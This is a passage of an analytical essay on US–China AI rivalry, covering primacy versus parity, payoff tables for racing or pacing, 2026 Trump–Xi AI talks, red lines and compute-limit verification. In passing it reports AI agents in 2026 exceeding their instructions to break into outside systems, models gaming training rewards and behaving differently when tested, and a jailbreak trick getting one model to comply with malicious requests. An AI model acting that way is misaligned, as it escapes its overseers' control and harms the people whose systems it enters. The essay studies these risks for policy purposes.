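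No one has attempted a coup of this kind, and the argument depends on AI that can replace most soldiers and officials. Plotters would also need AI they could trust. The OpenAI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 exceeded their instructions, so plotters could not have relied on them. But this safeguard weakens as developers make their models more obedient.

A national lead does not necessarily concentrate power at home. The United States is ahead of China partly because several companies compete, and each can expose or match what another does. Power is more likely to become concentrated if the government merges them into a single secret project to protect the lead, or if one company gets far ahead of the rest. A trailing state could also centralise its AI. In China the Communist Party already controls the army and the courts, so there are fewer formal restraints to lose, but its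 leader still depends on officers and officials who could refuse an order.

### Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie on the balance of power

Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie (2024) argue in *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that the balance of power among states has held partly because the states were fairly equal. They add that if a few countries adopted AI much faster than others, relations between countries would become far less predictable. If AI systems became practically independent political and military powers, the old balance would give way to an uncharted "disequilibrium", in which societies would collapse from within and wars would spread between them.

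They also expect a security dilemma, driven more by fear than by pride. Whoever first had superintelligence might try to make sure nobody else got it, and would assume its rival was considering the same. Companies could hide their work or publish misleading research, and a sudden breakthrough could change who was ahead, so leaders would put speed and secrecy before safety.

The essay is persuasive about uncertainty, since even the public scores of released models leave a margin of several months. Its historical claim is weaker. After 1991 the United States was far stronger than any other state, and no great powers went to war with each other. Wohlforth would say the inequality was the reason. Kissinger and colleagues could answer that AI may produce a much larger inequality, faster than governments can adapt. China and Russia also kept their nuclear weapons after 1991, so the period doesn't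 show how they would behave if they feared losing that protection.

### The dispute over "AGI realism"

Under the name "AGI realism," Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that America must lead. Critics drawing on international relations research object that a policy can strengthen one country while making the world, and eventually that country, less safe. A drive for American dominance could push other states to band together against the United States. If the American lead then proved temporary, the United States might have to use military threats to make others follow its AI rules.

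The critics also point out that most wars are limited. The American economy was more than a thousand times the size of Afghanistan's, but the Taliban returned to power in 2021 after 20 years of war, largely because they cared more about the outcome than Americans did. Better AI could have improved American tactics without changing how much either side cared. The critics accept that technology could decide an all-out war between great powers, but they think a strategy built around such a war makes it more likely.

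The critics recommend treating only particular uses of AI as security threats, such as its use in weapons or the unrestricted release of dangerous models. Governments could then compete over those uses while cooperating on others. This is sensible where uses are easy to separate, but a general-purpose model that can find flaws in software can help people repair it or attack it. The critics' warning that other states will join forces is also less certain than it sounds, since Layne's similar forecast did not come true for at least 15 years.

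### Can restraint, allies and elections check a leader?

Supporters of primacy reply that a restrained leader can provide order by protecting shipping, discouraging its allies from building nuclear weapons and setting rules that other countries find useful. The political scientist John Ikenberry attributes the peace among major powers to the institutions through which the United States led and to other states' wide acceptance of American leadership. Monteiro objects that this explanation depends on how the United States behaves, not on its primacy. A different leader, or a different American president, might ignore the same institutions. Layne adds that other states have reasons to counterbalance a powerful leader even when they do not expect it to attack them.

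Allies and elections limited American action in Iraq only slowly. France and Germany opposed the invasion but could not stop it, and Congress had authorised it in 2002 by large majorities. Voters turned against the governing party in 2006, and the last American troops of that war left at the end of 2011. The United States elects a new House every two years, but most careful estimates put the AI lead at less than a year, so a government could gain, use and lose a technical advantage before the next election.

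America's allies have more influence over Washington on AI than they had on Iraq. American companies depend on chips from Taiwan, memory from South Korea and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands, so Washington would damage its own lead if it drove those suppliers away. The suppliers also use American technology, and some rely on American protection, but Washington still has a reason to listen to them. China has fewer allies of this kind and no competitive national elections. If it gained primacy, the main external restraints on it would be its customers, its remaining foreign suppliers and other states' nuclear weapons.

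Restraint can also help a leader last. In *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014), Monteiro argued that the United States could keep its military advantage for a long time, but only if it accommodated the economic growth of its main competitors, including China. A state whose economy is growing has less reason to risk a military challenge. This advice is hard to reconcile with broad controls meant to hold back Chinese AI, because the same chips serve both civilian growth and military power.

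### Signs of overreach in Washington and Beijing

An observer could watch both governments for the same behaviour.

| Sign | In Washington | In Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Officials overstate the lead | The president gives a figure well above independent estimates and no agency corrects it | State media announce breakthroughs in chips or models that outside tests do not confirm |
| Demands grow with the lead | The government tells China to give up something that Beijing considers vital | The government tells the United States to leave its bases in Asia |
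| Force becomes easier to use | The president attacks weaker states without a vote in Congress or a plan for what follows | The navy blockades or seizes disputed territory after refusing talks |
| Partners have less choice | Allies face penalties for using Chinese models | Countries lose access to minerals for using American models |
| Restraints at home weaken | One office controls most military AI, and the president dismisses the people who inspect it | The party leader takes direct command of AI forces and removes officers who object |

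Some of these things already happen, and a government may do them for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, the US president followed a long American practice when he bombed Iran in 2025 without seeking a vote in Congress. China used its control of minerals as leverage while it was behind in AI. Such acts support the hubris argument only if their frequency rises and falls with a state's lead.

Either government could check its own judgement more directly by having officials estimate, as a percentage, the chance that the rival will match a particular model by a particular date, and then comparing these forecasts with what happens. Within a year or two, officials would know whether they were overrating their lead. Training could also reduce the error, since Friedman found that two minutes of it significantly reduced officials' overconfidence.

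## Weighing one state's primacy against a rival's surge

Even if primacy tempts American leaders to overreach, a Chinese lead could do more harm. A government deciding how hard to compete has to compare both outcomes with a third, in which neither country gets far ahead.

### The case against letting China surge

China's neighbours have the most immediate reason to fear a Chinese lead. China took control of Scarborough Shoal from the Philippines in 2012, and in 2016 it rejected an international tribunal's ruling against its claims in the South China Sea. In 2020, after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19, China imposed heavy tariffs on Australian barley and wine. Better AI could add to this pressure by helping China hack a neighbour's power grid or track American ships coming to that neighbour's aid. Japan and the Philippines have no nuclear weapons, so their safety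 depends partly on whether the United States would fight for them.

A second fear is repression. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that AI could replace the people who watch and punish dissenters, just as it could free a ruler from relying on soldiers and officials. In Xinjiang, Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and communications monitoring to control ethnic minorities. According to Anthropic, China's exports of such technology have helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent.

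A government that relied on AI for this would also be harder to overthrow. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. Other commanders obeyed, so his refusal didn't save the protesters, but an automated force would remove the possibility of such a refusal.

The risk of repression is a good reason to fear the Chinese state having AI, but a weaker reason for the United States to race. China can repress its own people with models that are six months behind the best American ones. An American lead might limit what China sells abroad, but it would do little to protect people in Xinjiang.

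The third fear is that China could gain power over the United States itself. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggests that a country three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR measured, they would double ten times in three years, and the leader's AI could do tasks about 1,000 times as long as its rival's. China is now four to eight months behind, so it would have to gain 40 to 44 months on the United States to lead by three years.

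Smaller leads can still matter in hacking. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to its Mythos Preview model, and the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into American infrastructure before anyone repaired the flaws.

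On 8 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter", including America's large defence budget. The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* suggests he was addressing Americans who object to data centres near their homes. He also ruled out a pause, saying China would not pause, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. A week later he described an ordinary contest for customers, telling Congress that Chinese firms distil closed American models and that the United States needs more open-source models of its own, as Revell (2026) reports in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*.

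Bessent's first claim is too strong unless China gains a decisive strategic advantage. The same obstacles protect each country from the other's lead, and American missile submarines are harder to find than Chinese ones. A Chinese surge would therefore threaten Taiwan, Japan and the Philippines well before it threatened American survival.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic published its paper in May 2026 to argue for tighter controls. The paper assumes that AI able to transform the economy and the balance of power will have arrived by 2028, and it describes two scenarios for where the competition could be by then.

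In the first scenario, the United States stops chip smuggling, restricts Chinese access to foreign data centres and chipmaking equipment, and curbs distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing, so China doesn't match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Chinese companies can sell AI only to a small group of autocracies. The lead attracts allies, whose purchases and support extend it, and Washington gains leverage over Beijing on trade and AI governance.

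In the second scenario, the United States leaves the gaps open or loosens its controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China adopts them faster in its economy and armed forces. Its hackers break into more critical systems in the United States and elsewhere. Cheap Chinese models, running in data centres built by Huawei and Alibaba, spread through poorer countries and give Beijing influence there.

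The difference between the scenarios depends on several assumptions. Anthropic treats compute as the main limit on Chinese AI and expects China to remain short of it. It cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. This assumption is fairly well supported, since Chinese executives also complain about the shortage. The assumption that the United States can enforce its controls is less certain. Anthropic also considers models' ability more important than their adoption, although it accepts that China could make up for weaker models by using them more effectively. Finally, it assumes that the democracies would use their lead well.

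The second scenario is much milder than the one Bessent fears, because China is still slightly behind. The gap looks similar in size to the one in December 2026. Anthropic's summary mentions that China might overtake America, but the detailed scenarios compare only American primacy and near parity, so they can't show how likely or how bad a Chinese lead would be.

Even in the first scenario, a few American companies share the frontier, so they would still be racing each other. Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones, and it would gain from the policies it recommends.

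### How American primacy looks from Beijing

To a Chinese official, Anthropic's better scenario would look like a threat. In it, the United States could pressure Beijing, and Chinese companies would lose most of their foreign customers. Amodei also wants a coalition of democracies to deny chips to its adversaries and to "contain and outcompete" regimes still committed to repression. China's Communist Party could reasonably assume that he counts it among those regimes.

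Chinese documents describe American power in similar terms. In *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), China's State Council Information Office accuses "a certain country" of seeking "absolute strategic superiority" through more weapons, greater combat readiness and confrontation between blocs. A University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2025) identifies the country as the United States. The white paper also lists missile defence and military AI among the developments upsetting the balance between attack and defence.

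According to the same document, China built nuclear weapons to resist "nuclear threats and blackmail" and to break an existing monopoly. This account has some basis. In 1955, during a crisis over islands near Taiwan, President Eisenhower said publicly that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons like any other munition against military targets. Chinese leaders therefore have a precedent for answering an American technological advantage by developing the same technology themselves, at great cost.

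Official documents are written to persuade, and China's conduct doesn't always match them. China says in the white paper that it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum level it needs and never joins an arms race. The US Defense Department estimates that China had slightly more than 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 in 2024. China may see the new warheads as a response to American missile defences, but its neighbours can't be sure that it will use them only for deterrence. UTS describes a Chinese tradition of putting military modernisation and secrecy ahead of reassurance.

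In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, Xi (2026) told a conference in Shanghai that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He opposed applying the idea of national security too broadly and placing one country's security above that of others. In June, a foreign ministry spokeswoman had said that major countries should not own AI, according to Anadolu's *China rejects AI rivalry, calls for cooperation* (2026).

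Both governments are also competing for partners. Sajid (2026), in *China says nations free to choose AI models*, describes how China's foreign ministry responded to reports that Washington would warn members of the US AI initiative against joining incompatible ones. The ministry said it opposed forcing countries to take sides. A month earlier, 29 countries had signed an agreement to set up the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* interprets the white paper's chapter on emerging technologies as a bid to shape the rules. China may sincerely oppose American dominance and also want more influence for itself.

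The director of an institute at Fudan University puts the complaint more sharply in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. He blames American policy on "hegemonic anxiety", which leads Washington to treat a narrowing gap as an attack. When American restrictions hurt China, he writes, China will strengthen its technology and defences, and Washington may call this a new threat and restrict it further. This is a fair description of a security dilemma, though he treats only the American fear as unreasonable. He adds that China will not give up its right to develop advanced technology.

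Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, said China would never allow any country to dominate AI and was therefore pushing for "AI leadership" itself. An American official could defend American leadership in almost the same words.

### Is China racing towards superintelligence?

China can oppose American dominance without trying to build superintelligence first. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that people linked to the United States "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance. He found no support for it in China's public statements or in how it invests and concentrates resources. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that governments were investing little in frontier models, researchers were still moving between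 the two countries, and many leading models were open-weight. States racing for a decisive weapon would probably have behaved differently.

Chinese policy also emphasises practical uses. In his speech, Xi talked about smart home devices, "intelligent manufacturing" and upgrading traditional industries. Nation Thailand's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* (2026) reports that more than 80% of major Chinese industries had adopted AI, though it doesn't say what counts as adoption. Chinese officials say daily use of AI, measured in units of text and other data, rose more than 1,000-fold in two years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China’s Xi says no country should dominate AI* (2026). These figures show strong interest in using AI, but a country can spread today's models while pursuing superintelligence.

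China shows signs of growing interest in AGI and superintelligence. DeepSeek has long named AGI as its goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called superintelligence the ultimate aim. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. The South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping says ‘one country’ cannot monopolise AI* (2026) reports that Xi's appearance at the 2026 conference was seen as a sign that AI had become part of China's wider geopolitical strategy.

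Some of the evidence from 2025 has also weakened. Anthropic reports that Chinese companies are starting to keep their best models private. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States. A shortage of chips makes China's intentions harder to judge, because a government that can't build enormous data centres may look as if it doesn't want them.

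The evidence best fits the view that China's leading companies want superintelligence, while its government mainly wants useful AI but won't accept American dominance. Bessent's claim that China won't pause may be right about the companies, but the government is much less certain to refuse if the United States offers to slow down too.

### Two mistakes about Soviet missiles

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence forecast that the Soviets could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961 analysts had cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, but the United States still went on to deploy 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to offset American superiority.

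The United States made the opposite mistake a few years later. In 1965 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said that Soviet leaders had decided they had lost the race in numbers and were not trying to catch up. By 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,600 intercontinental missiles and the United States had 1,054.

In the first case, American analysts saw a rival's early success and forecast rapid growth. In the second, McNamara treated temporary Soviet restraint as lasting. People who expect a Chinese surge could be repeating the first mistake, while those reassured that China isn't racing could be repeating the second. Intentions could also change faster in AI, because redirecting existing data centres takes a government much less time than building missile silos.

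### The three risks of a race

In their October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues warn that if the United States races to beat China, it could provoke China into racing too. They discuss the risk of being overtaken and explain how a race could also lead to war or to a loss of control.

Faster military AI would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and some states might let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons. A government might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems, so both sides could expect to win.

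Developers could lose control of AI because they train it by rewarding results, and capable systems often earn the reward in ways nobody intended. These systems can also often tell when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently as a result. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50% or higher. A race makes losing control more likely because officials may accept a high risk of it if they think falling behind is just as bad.

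Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that making AI obey its developers would remove only one of the major dangers. Whoever controlled obedient AI could still misuse it, and a frightened rival could still start a war. A rapid series of disruptions could make societies collapse, or people could gradually hand over power to AI because each company and government feared losing to competitors. Laws and treaties can reduce these dangers, but they take time. Racing would also hurt safety research. If it doubled the pace of development, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaced it.

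They illustrate the choice with a series of payoffs, starting from the assumptions of people who want to race and changing one number at each step. Higher numbers are better for the state making the choice.

| Step in the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions of people who want to race | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Add the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
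| Add doubts that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Add the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the first two rows, a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. In the third, racing is never worse, and it is better if there is any chance the rival will race. A state has reason to hold back only in the last row, and only if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will hold back too. The case against racing therefore depends more on the benefits of cooperation than on doubts about decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the numbers matters, so the one-in-three threshold is illustrative.

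### If only one side holds back

In every row of that table, a state fares worst if it holds back while its rival races. This is the main objection to restraint. If China raced alone, Americans would still face the risk that Chinese developers lost control of their AI, along with a greater risk of Chinese domination.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a state should do if it is certain its rival will race. They argue that such certainty is unrealistic, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race. A state that holds back can also use deterrence or offer cooperation. Their argument is persuasive while China's intentions remain unsettled, but much less so if China has already decided to race.

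Restraint by one side can still reduce the danger. Suppose each racing country has a 10% chance of losing control of its AI, and the two risks are independent. If both race, the chance that at least one loses control is 19%. If one holds back, it is 10%. Restraint by the leader may reduce the danger more, but only while it stays ahead, because its AI is likely to reach the most dangerous stage first and the follower would have less to copy.

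A government also has to decide how bad each outcome would be. Let D be the amount by which racing reduces the chance of domination by the rival, L the amount by which it raises the chance of losing control, and k how many times worse losing control would be. Considering only these two dangers, racing makes sense if

D > k × L.

If racing reduced the chance of Chinese domination by 6 percentage points and raised the chance of losing control of AI by 2, it would be worthwhile only if losing control were less than three times as bad as Chinese domination. People who think losing control could mean human extinction would probably consider it much more than three times as bad. Those who doubt that AI could escape control would put the added risk near zero and favor racing.

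### Comparing three outcomes

Here, primacy means a lead of at least a year or two that has given the leading country greater power. Near parity means that neither country is far enough ahead to impose its will, which is roughly the case today.

| | American primacy | Chinese primacy | Near parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of war | Higher for weaker states; China may attack before the lead is complete | Higher around Taiwan and the South China Sea; the United States may attack first | Less to gain from attacking, but more fear of a sudden breakthrough |
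| Pressure on safety | Less from China, but American companies still compete | Less from the United States; effect on Chinese companies unknown | High, unless both countries slow down |
| Abuse of power | Courts, elections and rival companies limit it at home, but less so abroad | Few formal limits at home or abroad | Each government can abuse power at home, but the other limits it abroad |
| Ease of correcting mistakes | Open criticism and elections help, but slowly | Depends mainly on the party's leaders | Each country can learn from the other's mistakes, but neither can easily slow down alone |

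Some evidence supports the entries on war against weaker states. The United States entered major wars more often after 1991 than during the Cold War. Chinese primacy has no recent precedent. China has pressured the Philippines and Australia, but it has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. The entries on attacks by a frightened rival are judgements.

Direct evidence shows that American companies feel competitive pressure, but how Chinese primacy would affect safety is largely a guess. Anthropic notes that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. In a CAISI test, a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick, compared with 8% for American models. These results concern misuse by customers, and a Chinese company with a long lead might be more careful. The worst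 known cases of AI agents breaking into outside systems in 2026 involved American models.

The entries on abuse of power rest on good evidence about each country's present institutions, and on judgement about whether AI would weaken them. The evidence on correcting mistakes is thin, but two cases suggest that governments can persist with a costly policy for years. China kept its strict Covid-19 restrictions for almost three years, then dropped them within weeks after protests. The American war in Iraq lasted more than eight years.

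Chinese primacy is the worst of the three outcomes for anyone who wants people to be able to criticise and replace their government. Near parity seems slightly better than American primacy because it leaves each power able to resist the other. The main advantage of American primacy is extra time to work on safety, but American companies and officials have so far shown little willingness to use it. The preference for near parity over American primacy rests mostly on judgement.

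### Assumptions that change the ranking

The ranking changes if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage and its owner could control it. Near parity would then end as soon as one country built it, leaving a choice between American and Chinese primacy, and American primacy would be better by the same standard. The argument for racing assumes that superintelligence would be both decisive and controllable.

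If superintelligence is decisive but nobody can control it, the pace of development matters more than who leads. A dominant United States could slow down without China's consent, so its primacy would be the safest outcome under a cautious government and possibly the most dangerous under a reckless one. If the two countries were nearly even, slowing down would require both to agree.

The difference between American and Chinese primacy would also shrink if American institutions failed. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home. Amodei wants democracies to lead, but he doubts that such powerful AI can safely be left entirely to either governments or companies. He proposes banning fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and subjecting those used abroad to oversight by courts and legislators. If the United States gained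 primacy without such limits, whether it would abuse its power less than China would depend largely on who was president.

The ranking also depends on who makes it. The Philippines has good reason to prefer American primacy to near parity, because China claims waters that the Philippines considers its own. Iran, which the United States bombed in 2025, has good reason to prefer near parity.

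## Choosing what the two powers can agree on

As long as the United States and China stay nearly even, neither can slow down for long unless the other does too. Whether they could agree to slow down together depends on how dangerous each government thinks racing is and whether each could catch the other cheating.

### When joint restraint pays

Suppose a government scores winning the race as 1, losing it as 0, and joint pacing as 0.5. A catastrophe, such as losing control of AI, counts as −1 for both sides and happens with probability p if anyone races. A government that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe, so it can expect

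(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p.

Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss 0 and a catastrophe −1, and that racing by either or both governments leads to catastrophe with probability p. A government that races while its rival paces can expect 1 − 2p, which beats the 0.5 it can expect from joint pacing only if p is below 25%. If both race and have equal chances of winning, each can expect 0.5 − 1.5p. A government that paces while its rival races can expect −p, because it can only lose or suffer the catastrophe.

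| What happens | Value to a government if p is 10% | Value if p is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It races alone | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Both race | 0.35 | −0.1 |
| It paces alone | −0.1 | −0.4 |

At 10%, each government does better by racing, whatever its rival does, though both would be better off if both paced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the game named in the title of RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). Trust alone can't solve it, because each government would race even if it were certain its rival would pace.

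At 40%, the same payoffs make an assurance game. Pacing is the best reply to pacing, and racing is the best reply to racing. A government should then pace if it thinks the chance of its rival pacing is higher than

(1 − p) / 3p.

That is 78% if p is 30%, 50% if it is 40%, and 33% if it is 50%. The more dangerous racing looks, the less trust an agreement needs. But both governments have to see the danger. If Washington put p at 10% and Beijing at 40%, Washington would race, and Beijing would race too because it expected Washington to.

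Verification can make an agreement hold even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose inspectors have a chance d of catching a secret race early enough for the other side to join it on equal terms. With p at 10%, the cheater can expect 0.8 × (1 − d) + 0.35 × d, which is less than the 0.5 from keeping the agreement once d exceeds two-thirds. Inspectors therefore have to catch most violations quickly, but they can miss some.

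The 25% threshold depends on the scores. Someone who thinks a catastrophe could mean human extinction might score it −10 instead of −1, and would then prefer joint pacing at any risk above about 5%.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on President Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May covers aircraft, beef, rare earths and two new boards for trade and investment, but not AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors, according to CFR's *Trump Wraps China Visit* (2026). On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the presidents had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

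Anthropic's Mythos Preview gave Beijing a reason to talk. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society explains that Chinese officials first suspected the model was American hype or a pretext for shutting China out, but later worried that American companies would have powerful hacking tools while Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure stayed exposed.

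The first AI dialogue took place in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then came to Washington for a state visit. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* reports that the White House announced a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits, with its next exchange "by November 2026". The White House also announced a channel for reporting incidents. The two sides agreed to use Trump's preferred name for the technology. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they didn't say which incidents would count or what each would have to tell the other.

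Trump made clear that the dialogue would not slow American companies, telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He also said that a country in the lead doesn't open its technology to the other side. Beijing said it was willing to keep talking but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

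The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to stay under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

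The leaders' understanding on human control of military AI appears in no written statement from the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's account of the meeting mentions human control but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

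Also on 20 November, Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) points out that he gave no content, date or method. Still, the announcement was a change from September. Trump explained that the technology "may be too super", which suggests that he had become more worried about AI itself. But he had also rejected any "globalist regulation" of it during his visit to Shenzhen.

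It isn't clear whether the promised November exchange took place. Nine days before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The presidents did discuss AI, but by early December neither government appeared to have announced a separate session of the dialogue. The exchange may have happened in private. The trade talks were much easier to follow. The Board of Trade met by video on 13 November (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026), and its farm group met in Beijing ten days later (News, *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade*, 2026).

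Military talks also moved forward in November, with a two-day meeting on crisis communications in Washington and another in Shanghai on unsafe encounters at sea. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that a memorandum on preventing accidents has moved more slowly, partly because American officials disagree about it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

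### Incident notices and shared research

Incident notices would require the least of either side. The two governments would need a list of reportable incidents, a deadline, and officials on each side who can understand a technical report. For example, they could agree to warn each other within 24 hours if one of their companies' AI agents broke into a network in the other country. A 1971 agreement provides a precedent. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon.

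The main benefit is that a government would be less likely to mistake a runaway agent for an attack. In *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue that the United States could gain from such cooperation without trusting China, sharing models or slowing down. They acknowledge that reporting a failure embarrasses the country that reports it and may show attackers where to strike.

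A government could cheat by keeping quiet, and its rival would find out only if investigators traced the break-in. It could also pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. The channel might fail in a crisis even if neither government cheated. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

Shared safety research would need scientists who can meet regularly and topics that both governments consider harmless. Tests of whether a model deceives its users are a good candidate. Tests of hacking ability are harder to share, since people can learn how to hack from a good test. In the DigiChina forum, Paul Triolo suggests going further and finding a way for China to use advanced American AI for defence, such as repairing flaws in its infrastructure.

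Either side could hold back its best results without the other noticing, but would gain little by doing so. China would probably learn more at first, because American researchers have stronger models to study. The United States would gain if Chinese developers tested their models more thoroughly. Joint research could also bring the two governments' estimates of p closer together. Unless that happens, neither has much reason to accept stronger limits.

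### Red lines

A red line forbids a particular use of AI or a particular step in developing it. In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. That rule is easy to accept because neither president would want a machine to start a nuclear war.

The 2026 understanding on military operations covers much more, and its value depends on what counts as human involvement. That could mean a commander approving an entire operation in advance or confirming each strike. VOA quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council as saying that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an enemy does. Requiring a person to confirm each strike would slow both China and the United States, and whichever relied more on fast automated decisions would lose more speed.

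Cheating would be very hard to detect. The same drone can wait for a person's approval or attack without it, depending on its software, and that software could be changed after an inspection. Investigators might find evidence after a battle, for example if a weapon had reacted faster than any person could.

Other red lines would apply to development, such as a ban on letting AI design its successors without human supervision. In 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill proposed that governments commit in advance to pause briefly once AI crossed a threshold, and to use the pause for a global convention that would write treaties for what came next. A government that doubts AI will ever reach the threshold gives up little by promising. But the leading country would face the strongest temptation to break its promise when it crossed the threshold, and other countries could confirm the crossing only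 if they could see inside its companies.

### Verified pacing

Pacing between the two powers, the last of the three steps in Amodei's plan, would need a shared measure of progress and inspectors with access to both countries' companies. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic show that outsiders can do this work in one American company. A Chinese inspector there would be much harder to accept, because inspectors often need to see the same information a spy would want to steal.

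The two governments would also have to decide what to limit, and the choice would affect who gained.

| Type of limit | Effect on a six-month American lead |
|---|---|
| Both countries advance at half their usual speed | The gap in ability stays the same, and China needs 12 months to close it instead of six |
| Both countries stop at the same level of ability | China reaches that level six months after the United States, and the lead disappears |

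American negotiators would therefore prefer a speed limit, and Chinese negotiators would prefer a ceiling. One compromise would be a series of ceilings. Both countries would have to reach each ceiling safely before either could go further. The United States would lead for part of each stage but could never get more than one stage ahead.

A cheating government would train a model in secret or understate what its best model could do. Inspectors could look for chips that had disappeared from a company's records, data centres that used more electricity than their declared work required, or a product much better than anything the company had declared. Employees might also report violations, although this would be riskier in China. None of these signs is fully reliable, so a good system would combine several.

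### Limits on compute

Limiting compute is attractive mainly because large data centres are hard to hide. In November 2025 MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 calculations and monitored those above 10^22. Training DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 calculations by the usual estimate, so the draft would ban training a new model on that scale.

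Members would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into a monitored facility. MIRI could set the limit there because a group that small trains slowly. An H100 can do about 10^15 calculations a second, and a training run typically uses perhaps 40% of that, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10^24 calculations. A cheater would need hundreds of chips to finish in a reasonable time, and that many would be harder to hide than 16.

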